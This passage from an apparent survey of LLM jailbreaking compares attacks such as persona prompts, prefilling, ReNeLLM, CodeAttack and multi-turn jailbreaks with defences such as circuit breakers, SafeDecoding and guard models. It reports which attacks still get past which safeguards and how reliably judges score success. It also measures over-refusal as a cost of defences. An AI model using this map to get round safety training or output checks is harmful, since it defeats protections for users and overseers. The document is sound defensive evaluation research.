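Meta's training stopped most attacks that set an instruction against the model's safety rules. Personas, prefix injection and refusal suppression each succeeded on at least 94% of requests on Vicuna but at most 19% on Llama 2. The training did much less against attacks that disguise the request as a different task. SequentialBreak, CodeAttack and ReNeLLM had success rates at most ten percentage points lower on Llama 2 than on Vicuna.

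This fits the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described. Safety fine-tuning can teach a model to prioritise refusal when two instructions conflict, but it seems to carry over poorly to requests in forms that the safety examples did not cover. FlipAttack and translation fall between these two cases. Vicuna answered almost all of those prompts, so Llama 2, which has the same base model, could probably read them too, but it refused many.

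The disguises also had more tries than the personas, but this explains little of the gap, since plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded 4% of the time with 5 tries and 9% with 36.

The suffix results are weaker evidence about the training, because Luo and Han fixed the suffixes in advance. Two of the five GCG suffixes and three of the five DSN suffixes came from searches on Llama-2-7B itself, which helps explain DSN's 97%. Adaptive's ready-made prompt reached only 2%, although Andriushchenko and colleagues' search on Llama 2 had succeeded on every request. Safety training can therefore make a model resist particular strings but not the search that produces them. None of the GCG or DSN suffixes came from searches on Llama-3.1-8B, so its 40% and 30% probably understate what a direct search would achieve.

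Newer models can be easier to attack than older ones. Of Luo and Han's 19 attacks, 14 did better on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama 2 and only four did worse. One possible reason is that Meta made later models less cautious because Llama 2 refused many harmless requests. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for jailbreak prompts built from AdvBench requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe answers to 86.5% of them, the best of six models and modes, compared with 75.6% for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 52.0% when it reasoned before answering.

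Qwen3.5-9B seems to be much better protected than its predecessor, Qwen3-8B. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on undefended models, with GPT-4o as judge. If every answer that GPT-4o did not count as a successful defence is a jailbreak, the average success rate was 33% on Qwen3-8B and 5% on Qwen3.5-9B. The AIM persona fell from 58% to 0%, and translation from 58% to 1%. ReNeLLM fell from 90% to 31%, but was still by far the most successful attack on the newer model. It was also the most successful on Llama-3.2-3B, at 28% compared with an average of 5%.

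The same paper gives an average of 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the contrast with Llama-3.2-3B is hard to trust. The cipher attack succeeded every time on all three models in the main comparison, including Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than 9% of the time on any of the nine models in a second comparison. Dang and colleagues may have used different attack prompts in the two comparisons.

### R2D2 and circuit breakers

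Adversarial training puts attacks into the training itself. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench in 2024, keeps a pool of GCG suffixes and goes on improving them as the model learns to resist. R2D2 changes the weights to make the agreeable opening that GCG aims for unlikely:

loss = −log(1 − p(target opening)) − log p(refusal)

Both probabilities are for the model's answer to a request with a suffix attached. The training also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

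Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, took a different approach. As a model reads and writes, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Circuit breakers change the representations that arise while the model is producing harmful text, so that it cannot easily continue. The loss has two parts:

loss = a · max(0, cos(h(s), h′(s))) + b · ‖h(r) − h′(r)‖

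Here h is the original model's representation, h′ is the new model's, s is harmful text, and r is text on which the model should behave as before. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first part turns the new representation of s away from the original until they are at right angles, and then has no further effect. The second part penalises any change in the representation of r. Training begins with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both.

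A well-trained model rarely writes harmful answers, so it is hard to obtain the representations that accompany them. Zou, Phan and colleagues solved this by deleting the harmful requests from their examples and keeping only the answers, so that the model processes the harmful text without first processing a request it would refuse. They expected the method to work against unseen attacks because it targets the answer rather than the prompt.

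The table shows their results on HarmBench requests. TAP-T reuses prompts that TAP found on another model. Prefilling writes the start of the harmful answer for the model and lets it continue, which is easy for anyone who runs the model themselves. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
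|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained on, but PAIR and TAP-T remained mostly effective against it. It also had a much lower conversation score. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from Mistral's base model, not from the chat version in the first column, so the two columns are not an exact before-and-after comparison. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of every attack on both models, with almost no drop in the conversation score. The difference from ordinary refusal training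 is clearest with prefilling, which gets past the refusal by construction. Prefilling succeeded on 84.9% of requests on the original Llama-3-8B but on only 3.3% with circuit breakers.

### Later tests on Llama 3

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, suggest that ordinary refusal training breaks so easily because a single direction in a model's representations largely controls refusal. They computed this direction by subtracting the average representation of harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Removing it from the model's calculations was enough to disable refusal in all four models they examined, and all six of their attacks reduced its activity, by up to 83%.

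Their defence trains the model to refuse in several independent ways. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it along with all earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. On harmless prompts, a second loss term penalises departures from the original model's word probabilities. After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that removed just one direction per round, the rate rose to 97%. The training used 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts, nearly ten times as many examples as Zhang and colleagues allowed each method.

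Coalson and Hong compared the result with four other trained defences:

- Recovery training shows the model the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal.
- CAT trains the model to resist small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens.
- LAT does the same for representations in later layers.
- DeepRefusal removes a single refusal direction at random points and trains the model to refuse anyway.

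The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on 200 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. GCG and PAIR ran a new search against each defended model. The average covers six attacks, and general accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice or yes/no tests.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Average | General accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% | 61.2% | 6.4 |
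| Recovery training | 8.5% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| CAT | 1.0% | 15.5% | 3.0% | 62.1% | 5.3 |
| LAT | 4.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 59.1% | 6.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 60.8% | 5.5 |
| Fail-closed | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 61.0% | 6.1 |

All five defences cut the average by at least 70%, even though the strongest searches could adjust to the new weights. General accuracy hardly changed, but conversation scores fell, most sharply with recovery training. A test of general ability with only short factual answers would not have shown this damage. Some of these models also refuse many more harmless requests. The MT-Bench scores come from a different judge than the one Zou, Phan and colleagues used, so they can't be compared with theirs.

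The ranking of the defences is less certain than their overall benefit. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with the fail-closed method and 2.1% with LAT, a difference that could be due to chance. Results also varied by model. On Gemma2-9B, recovery training only reduced the average from 47.5% to 39.6%, and FlipAttack still succeeded on 21.5% of requests with the fail-closed method.

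*Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) trains models to reason about safety as they answer. It reports an average attack success rate of around 10% on HarmBench's 400 requests, for models including Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B.

Coalson and Hong's attacks were fairly weak on Llama-3-8B, with an average success rate of 10.9% with no defence. *SoK* tested circuit breakers against 13 attacks that averaged 41.6% on the same model. It reports the relative drop for each attack on HarmBench requests, and the approximate figures in the last column below are calculated from those drops. ActorBreaker spreads the request over several turns of conversation.

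| Attack | No defence | Relative drop | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 97% | 90% | 10% |
| ActorBreaker | 68% | 24% | 51% |
| ReNeLLM | 66% | 61% | 26% |
| CodeAttack | 57.5% | 29% | 41% |
| Translation | 47% | 78% | 10% |
| PAP | 39% | 96% | 2% |
| PAIR | 37% | 76% | 9% |

The other six attacks all fell below 5%, and the average over all 13 was about 12%. PAIR's 9% is close to the 7.5% that Zou, Phan and colleagues reported, which suggests their result was sound for that attack. *SoK* also found a small loss of accuracy on tasks such as logic and arithmetic.

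However, the success of circuit breakers depended more on the type of attack than their designers had hoped. CodeAttack and ReNeLLM, which had also got past Llama 2's safety training, kept much of their success. A harmful answer written as code or as the missing part of a table may produce different representations from the harmful answers in the training set, so the circuit breaker may not detect it. Circuit breakers also seem vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) counted 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B as successful.

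## Which defences come out ahead once costs and combinations are counted?

Input filters, prompt-level guards and safety fine-tuning act before the model writes its answer. Other defences change how the model picks each word, or check the finished answer. Any defence may also make the model refuse harmless requests, worsen its ordinary answers, or require more time and memory. A defence with a low attack success rate can therefore be a poor choice, and two defences with small drawbacks may work better together than one with large drawbacks.

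### SafeDecoding

A jailbreak makes an agreeable opening more likely than a refusal, but a refusal usually remains possible. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the probabilities Vicuna-7B gave to possible first tokens during a GCG attack. "Sure" had by far the highest probability, but words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", were still among the most likely. The SafeDecoding defence raises the probability of those words.

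The method needs a second copy of the model with extra safety training, which they call the expert. To train it, they had the original model answer 36 harmful requests and kept only the answers that GPT-4 recognised as refusals. When a prompt arrives, both copies read it, and SafeDecoding considers only the tokens that both rank highly. It gives each token x the score

p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets how much weight the difference gets. It then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives an agreeable word a probability of 0.8 and a refusing word 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.5 and 0.4. With α = 2, the scores are 0.2 and 0.75. The refusal is now nearly four times as likely as agreement, although the expert itself still slightly preferred to agree.

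On a harmless prompt, the two copies should mostly make similar predictions, so the formula changes little. SafeDecoding also applies the formula only to the first few tokens, which limits the extra computation and keeps the rest of the answer from becoming too cautious.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues report that SafeDecoding outperformed six other defences on five models. It did less well in Zhang and colleagues' grid for Vicuna-7B, which used 50 HarmBench requests and Llama-Guard-3-8B as judge, with no stated attempt budget. The average attack success rate against it was 31.3%, which ranks it tenth of 16 defences. It cut TAP's success rate from 76% to 16%, but AutoDAN still succeeded on 66% of requests and DeepInception on 60%. One possible reason is that the expert was trained on plain harmful requests. If that training does not carry over to a long role-play or story, the two copies make the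 same predictions and the formula has no difference to amplify.

### Checking the finished answer

A model can also review its own answer. In Bayoumi and colleagues' version, the model sees only the answer and an instruction to check it for harm, in a new context. If the model finds harm, a refusal replaces the answer. The attacker's prompt is absent, so it can't directly influence the check. But the model can catch only harm it recognises, and an attacker may ask for the answer in a form that the model misses.

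In Zhang and colleagues' grid, self-evaluation reduced the average attack success rate to 12.9% and completely stopped AutoDAN, GCG, TAP, ReNeLLM and SAA. Jailbroken still had a success rate of 46% and DeepInception 42%, and these two attacks accounted for more than half of the remaining successes. But many of DeepInception's apparent successes were harmless stories.

Aligner passes the answer to a separate, smaller model that rewrites it. With this defence, the average attack success rate was 26.5%. It cut AutoDAN's success rate from 92% to 10%, but GPTFuzzer's only from 88% to 76%.

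Guard models can also serve as output checks, which process the request and answer together and block the answer if they classify it as harmful. Zhang and colleagues did not include one in their grid, and they could not have tested Llama Guard 3 fairly because it was also their judge. It would have blocked every answer that it would otherwise have counted as a successful jailbreak.

Luo and Han used a different judge, HarmBench's classifier, and tested four guard models of seven or eight billion parameters. They had already excluded OpenAI's moderation service as an output check because it lowered answer quality by 16.6%. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna-7B for 100 JailbreakBench requests. The average relative drop covers the same attacks on both Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

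| Attack (attempt budget) | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | XGuard | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (15) | 100% | 6% | 24% | 12% | 46% | 4% |
| DSN (15) | 93% | 13% | 14% | 14% | 81% | 7% |
| Refusal suppression (5) | 94% | 4% | 9% | 6% | 52% | 2% |
| SequentialBreak (36) | 100% | 97% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 56% |
| ReNeLLM (80) | 91% | 39% | 38% | 42% | 91% | 11% |
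| Average relative drop | | 67.0% | 70.8% | 67.2% | 15.8% | 83.7% |
| Loss of answer quality | | 4.1% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Luo and Han measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. The loss is the relative drop in the share of comparisons the tested model wins, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

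Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did much better together than either did alone, because they miss different answers. In single runs of ReNeLLM, with 20 answers per request, the attack succeeded on about 60% of requests with no defence, 16% with Llama Guard 3 and 13% with WildGuard. With both guards, it succeeded on 3.75%, close to the roughly 3.5% expected if their mistakes were independent.

WildGuard can check prompts as well as answers, and which works better depends on the attack. ReNeLLM succeeded on 60% of requests when WildGuard checked the prompt and 38% when it checked the answer. For SequentialBreak, the figures were 23% and 65%. ReNeLLM disguises the request, but the answer still has to contain the harmful content. SequentialBreak places the request among other tasks, so the harmful part of the answer may be harder to spot among harmless text.

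### Attack success beside over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table shows over-refusal and the average attack success rate over 13 attacks for each defence. Excluding Prompt Guard, the last column lists a defence that does at least as well as the row's defence on both measures and better on at least one. DRO optimises a safety prompt using the model's internal representations.

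| Defence | Average attack success | Over-refusal | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 5.2% | Doubtful result |
| Goal prioritisation | 10.2% | 17.6% | None |
| Robustly aligned model | 11.8% | 93.2% | Goal prioritisation |
| Self-evaluation | 12.9% | 29.2% | Goal prioritisation |
| Safe Unlearning | 14.8% | 20.0% | Goal prioritisation |
| Self-reminder | 21.3% | 17.6% | Goal prioritisation |
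| Erase-and-check | 23.1% | 99.6% | Goal prioritisation |
| Aligner | 26.5% | 8.0% | None |
| In-context examples | 29.1% | 13.2% | Aligner |
| SafeDecoding | 31.3% | 14.0% | Aligner |
| Perplexity filter | 35.1% | 5.2% | None |
| Paraphrasing | 37.9% | 3.6% | None |
| SmoothLLM | 43.5% | 22.0% | Aligner |
| DRO | 43.8% | 16.8% | Aligner |
| Safe RLHF | 44.6% | 7.8% | Perplexity filter |
| Safety tuning | 56.8% | 6.4% | Perplexity filter |
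| No defence | 61.2% | 5.2% | Paraphrasing |

The four remaining defences are goal prioritisation, Aligner, the perplexity filter and paraphrasing. The choice between them depends on how much over-refusal an operator will accept. Moving from the perplexity filter to Aligner lowers average attack success by 8.6 points and raises over-refusal by 2.8 points. Moving from Aligner to goal prioritisation lowers attack success by another 16.3 points but raises over-refusal by 9.6 points.

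Erase-and-check and the robustly aligned model refuse nearly everything in XSTest, so their low attack success rates are of little use to an operator who must answer such questions. Zhang and colleagues' text lists the robustly aligned model and self-evaluation among the most effective defences but omits goal prioritisation, which had a lower attack success rate and refused fewer XSTest questions than either.

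Some of the gaps are small. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so Safe Unlearning's 20.0% and goal prioritisation's 17.6% would differ by only six prompts. AutoDAN still succeeded on 74% of requests against goal prioritisation, a serious weakness that an average can hide.

Prompt Guard has the best reported results, but they may not be reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that it stopped every attack and added no false refusals, whereas in Xin and colleagues' test, the setting that caught nearly every attack also flagged every harmless request. Zhang and colleagues may have used different settings for their two tests, or one of the figures may be wrong. Luo and Han's result for version 2, an average relative drop of 54.0% for a 0.8% loss of answer quality, is more believable.

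### Costs that XSTest misses

XSTest overstates how often some defences refuse ordinary requests, because its prompts are unusually likely to provoke a refusal. The robustly aligned model refused 93.2% of them, but it blocked only about a quarter of 805 ordinary instructions in a 2024 study by Xu, Liu and colleagues that used the same version of Vicuna.

XSTest can also miss a defence's harm to ordinary use. The perplexity filter added no refusals on XSTest, yet Luo and Han found that it lowered answer quality by 8.9%. Xu, Liu and colleagues' perplexity defence blocked between a quarter and a third of ordinary instructions. XSTest consists of short, plain questions, whereas real instructions may include code, lists or unusual names, which a perplexity filter is more likely to score as improbable. XSTest also doesn't detect answers that get worse without becoming refusals, as Vicuna-7B's often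 did under goal prioritisation.

In early 2024, Xu, Liu and colleagues tested seven defences for both protection and false alarms. They used attack prompts that had already worked on undefended models, so the share that got past each defence is not comparable with an attack success rate over requests. The best defence was Bergeron, which uses a second language model to help the first recognise dangerous material. It let through 29% of the attack prompts on Vicuna-7B, 11% on Llama-2-7B and 17% on GPT-3.5, along with at least 98% of the harmless instructions on each model. Aegis blocked almost every attack, but also almost every harmless instruction. OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, let through 90% of the attack prompts on Vicuna.

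*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of comparison to 49 models, 19 attacks and nine defences. An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer the top score of ten. Defences typically cut attack success by a third to a half, but no defence was best on all three of protection, computation and answer quality. Some used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some lowered answer quality by up to 25%.

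These results partly agree with Zhang and colleagues' table. In both studies, having a model review answers gave strong protection but greatly reduced usefulness, while the perplexity filter had little downside but gave weak protection. Paraphrasing looks better in *PandaGuard*, where it balanced all three measures well, than on Vicuna, where it left average attack success at 37.9%. The choice of attacks may explain this difference, because the strongest attack in *PandaGuard* on average was a random-search suffix attack, a kind that rewording can easily break.

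### What combinations add

Shang and Wei (2025), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, combined three defences: goal prioritisation, SmoothLLM and Llama Guard 3. They tested them on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B against four attacks, with 500 samples each and GPT-4o-mini as judge. Pairs of defences improved on single ones by 62% on average (range 31% to 99%). Using all three raised the average improvement to 72%, so the third defence added much less than the second. SmoothLLM also requires several extra runs of the model for each prompt. Shang and Wei don't report success rates for individual combinations or measure over-refusal, so their results don't show which pair to choose.

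Luo and Han's 2026 study does allow that choice. Luo and Han first picked the best defences at each stage, then combined them across stages and measured protection, answer quality, memory use and delay. The table shows their three recommended combinations, followed by two that gave slightly more protection. Attack success rates are for Vicuna, with the same requests, judge and attempt budgets as before. The delay is the change in Llama-3.1-8B's average response time on ordinary instructions.

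| Checks on the prompt | Self-reminder | Checks on the answer | Average relative drop | Loss of answer quality | Added parameters | Delay | Sequential-Break | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | No | None | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s | 9% | 43% |
| Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | No | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | 7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s | 20% | 4% |
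| Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | 9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s | 5% | 5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | Yes | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 98.2% | 14.3% | 30.1 billion | +1.97 s | 6% | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 97.9% | 14.9% | 42.1 billion | +0.09 s | 4% | 4% |

The pair of input filters needs by far the least memory and adds no delay, perhaps because blocking a prompt saves the time the model would have spent answering it. But ReNeLLM still succeeded against the pair on 43% of requests on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. The filters also lower answer quality slightly more than the six-part stack with the 97.4% drop, which checks prompts with gpt-oss-safeguard instead of WildGuard.

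That combination almost closes the gap, but it adds about two seconds per answer and needs 43 billion extra parameters, roughly six times as many as Vicuna has. The two combinations that protect better do so by less than a percentage point and reduce answer quality by over 14%, so Luo and Han do not recommend them.

The 94.6% for the four-model combination is probably slightly too low. In Luo and Han's tests, its two input filters alone stopped every attempt by Adaptive and refusal suppression, but these attacks succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests once the output checks were added. That should be impossible, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model. The combined run may have left out Prompt Guard 2. Correcting the figures would raise the average by about one point.

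Luo and Han also chose the defences stage by stage, so they may have missed defences that do poorly alone but work well together.

### Combinations on newer models

To check whether the recommendations depended on the old target models, Luo and Han tested them on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reasoning turned off. They used the same five attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, again with HarmBench's classifier as judge. The last two columns show how each combination affected ordinary answers and how many safe XSTest prompts it rejected. Neither model rejected any of these prompts without a defence.

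| Model and combination | Average relative drop | Change in answer quality | XSTest rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, two input filters | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, four models | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, six-part stack | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two input filters | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, four models | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
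| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, six-part stack | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |

The six-part stack also worked well on other models. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini, and only SequentialBreak succeeded on Gemini, on 16.5% of requests. The pair of input filters was again weak against ReNeLLM, which succeeded on 21.5% of requests on GPT-5.4-mini and 57% on Gemini.

The four-model combination protected GPT-5.4-mini better than the 92.3% indicates. With no defence, DSN worked on only four of 200 requests, so the fall to one counts as a relative drop of 75%. Across all five attacks, successes fell from 281 to 3.

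The pair of input filters rejected only three of the 250 XSTest prompts, the fewest of any combination, but did the most damage to ordinary answers. Luo and Han do not explain the difference. An operator who looked only at XSTest would miss the damage to ordinary answers.

### A layered defence that needs no second model

Bayoumi and colleagues built a combination that needs much less computation. It uses spotlighting and a self-reminder, then has the model review its own answer. The review produces a single word, so it takes far less computation than writing the answer. Their first version applied its guards only to prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks, so the final version applies the guards to every prompt.

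The table shows results for 300 HarmBench requests. Each request had one fixed prompt and one answer, which HarmBench's classifier judged. The over-refusal figures are for XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 22.8% |
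| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 25.6% |

Most of the improvement over spotlighting came from the review. Bayoumi and colleagues kept the answers it had blocked, so they could calculate the attack success rate without it. On Qwen, the two prompt-level guards together would have left the rate at 18.3%, only two points below spotlighting alone. The review cut it to 9.7%. On Llama, the review cut the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%, a difference of only six requests.

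A second prompt-level guard adds little because it fails for much the same reason as the first. Both depend on the model following an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The review happens afterwards, in a separate context.

The review also caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 refusals of safe prompts on Qwen, and 4 of 64 on Llama. The rest came from the prompt-level guards or from the model itself. A review with only one prompt-level guard, or none, might therefore keep much of the protection with fewer false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test either version.

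## How far does the ranking depend on how success is judged?

The comparisons so far used HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, GPT-4 or a list of refusal phrases to decide which answers counted as jailbreaks. These judges often disagree about the same answer. The order of the attacks can change with the judge, because each judge has trouble with particular kinds of answer, such as stories or garbled text, and some attacks produce far more of these than others. If each judge made mistakes equally often on every attack, the success rates would shift but the order would stay the same.

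### Kinds of judge

The cheapest way to judge an attack is to search the answer for phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and count the attack as successful if none appear. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found this was still the second most common method. Each research group had its own list of phrases. The list published with GCG leaves out "not legal" and "not ethical", so a refusal in those words could be counted as a jailbreak.

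A refusal may also contain no stock phrase. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give the example of a request for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the danger, but matching against the phrase list classified this as a successful jailbreak. Conversely, an answer that complies can be classified as a refusal if it contains "As an" or "Hello!", which are both on GCG's list.

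The second kind of judge is a classifier trained on labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier, built from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, checks whether the answer carries out the request. Llama Guard 3 checks whether the exchange falls into a category of unsafe content, which is slightly different. General moderation services suit testers even less, because they look for openly harmful language and can miss a calm, technical answer to a dangerous request.

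The third kind is a general language model that follows written scoring instructions. Some instructions ask only for a yes or no, and others for a rating from 1 to 10. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote a scoring guide that asks whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The three ratings combine into

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

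where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. Any refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but gets the lowest rating on both scales. An answer that doesn't refuse, with 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, scores (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625.

The guide produces a grade, so testers who want an attack success rate must choose a threshold. Nguyen et al. and Davis et al. both count scores above 0.5 as successes. The answer in the example would count as a success, but if it were rated 3 on both scales, it would score exactly 0.5 and count as a failure.

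### Checks against human labels

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share t of requests, and a judge recognises a share a of the real successes but also passes a share b of the failures. The judge then reports

measured rate = a·t + b·(1 − t)

Suppose a judge counts 90% of successful attacks as successes (a = 0.9), but also 20% of failed ones (b = 0.2). A true success rate of 50% is then measured as 55%, and a true rate of 10% as 27%. A defence that cut the true rate from 50% to 10% would stop 80% of the successful attacks, but the measured rate would fall by only about half. The order of two attacks can change when b is much higher for one of them, for example because its prompts produce confused answers that the judge counts as compliance.

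Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with people on 1,361 answers to 60 harmful requests. The answers came from 17 jailbreaks and four models, one of which had been trained not to refuse. Five people rated each answer, and the median of their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, served as the correct score. The table shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the human scores on average. It also shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

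| Judge | Average difference from human score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's scoring guide | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT's trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The phrase list did worse than a random ranking would on average. Jailbreaks that were good at preventing refusals often produced empty or incoherent answers, which the list counted as successes. StrongREJECT had some advantage in this test because its designers also chose the question that the human raters answered. HarmBench's classifier did almost as well without that advantage.

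Ran and colleagues found the same weakness in phrase lists on Vicuna-13B. They tested judges on 50 answers to GCG attacks, of which people had labelled 31 as successes and 19 as failures. GCG's own list correctly classified all 31 successes but only one of the failures, an accuracy of 64%. Calling every answer a success would have given 62%. The first version of Llama Guard did best, at 90%, while the newer Llama Guard 2 reached only 70%.

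Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge every result in their grid. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared it with two human raters on 97 answers and found agreement on 94.8%. In all five disagreements, both raters considered the answer safe but Llama Guard 3 counted it as a success. *MultiBreak* (2026), a harm benchmark for attacks spread over several turns, likewise found that a version of Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The grid's success rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The error is probably largest for attacks such as DeepInception, where Zhang and colleagues noticed harmless stories among the answers.

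Luo and Han checked four judges before choosing one. They labelled 500 answers themselves, 50 from each of ten experiments. A majority of automated judges had labelled half of these answers as jailbreaks. The table shows accuracy, followed by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for full agreement.

| Judge | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 82.0% (0.64) | 90.0% (0.80) |
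| GPT-4 | 81.4% (0.64) | 84.7% (0.69) |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 71.4% (0.38) | 74.7% (0.49) |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% (0.34) | 78.7% (0.57) |

RoBERTa is a small text classifier, and ShieldLM is a language model trained to detect unsafe answers. The judges' lower accuracy without defences probably reflects harder answers, so the table isn't evidence that judges do better when a defence is present. The percentages fit 350 answers without defences and 150 with them. In four of the ten experiments, the automated labels already looked doubtful, and all four must be in the group without defences. HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4 differ by only two answers out of the 350.

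GPT-4 followed the same scoring instructions in this check as in Souly and colleagues' test, where it ranked jailbreaks poorly. But the two tests used different attacks, and a judge that does well on one set may not do well on another. The tests may also have used the scores differently, since Souly and colleagues compared whole scales and Luo and Han compared yes-or-no verdicts.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge's error rate can look small for single answers but become serious when an attack has many tries. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of failed answers, independently each time, 80 tries would produce at least one false success on 55% of requests. HarmBench's classifier doesn't seem to make errors this often on ordinary refusals. When Luo and Han sent Llama 2 each plain request 80 times, only 9% of the requests ever produced a success, so false passes on refusals must be rare.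 The classifier could still make more mistakes on the strange answers that some attacks produce.

### Same instructions, different judge model

When a model judges success using a scoring guide, the result also depends on which model is the judge. Davis and colleagues kept the judging instructions the same and changed only the judge, using three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. The success rate of I-GCG, the refinement of GCG that Luo and Han also tested, ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge.

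StrongREJECT's guide did not solve the problem. These judge models gave refusals some credit, so their scores for refusals were wrong by about 0.30 on average. By contrast, when Souly and colleagues used the guide with GPT-4o-mini, it gave completely harmless answers an average score of 0.039.

Davis and colleagues propose a method that breaks the decision into smaller steps:

1. A model sees only the answer and writes the request that the answer would satisfy. It ignores anything the answer merely repeats or refuses.
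2. A second call to the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
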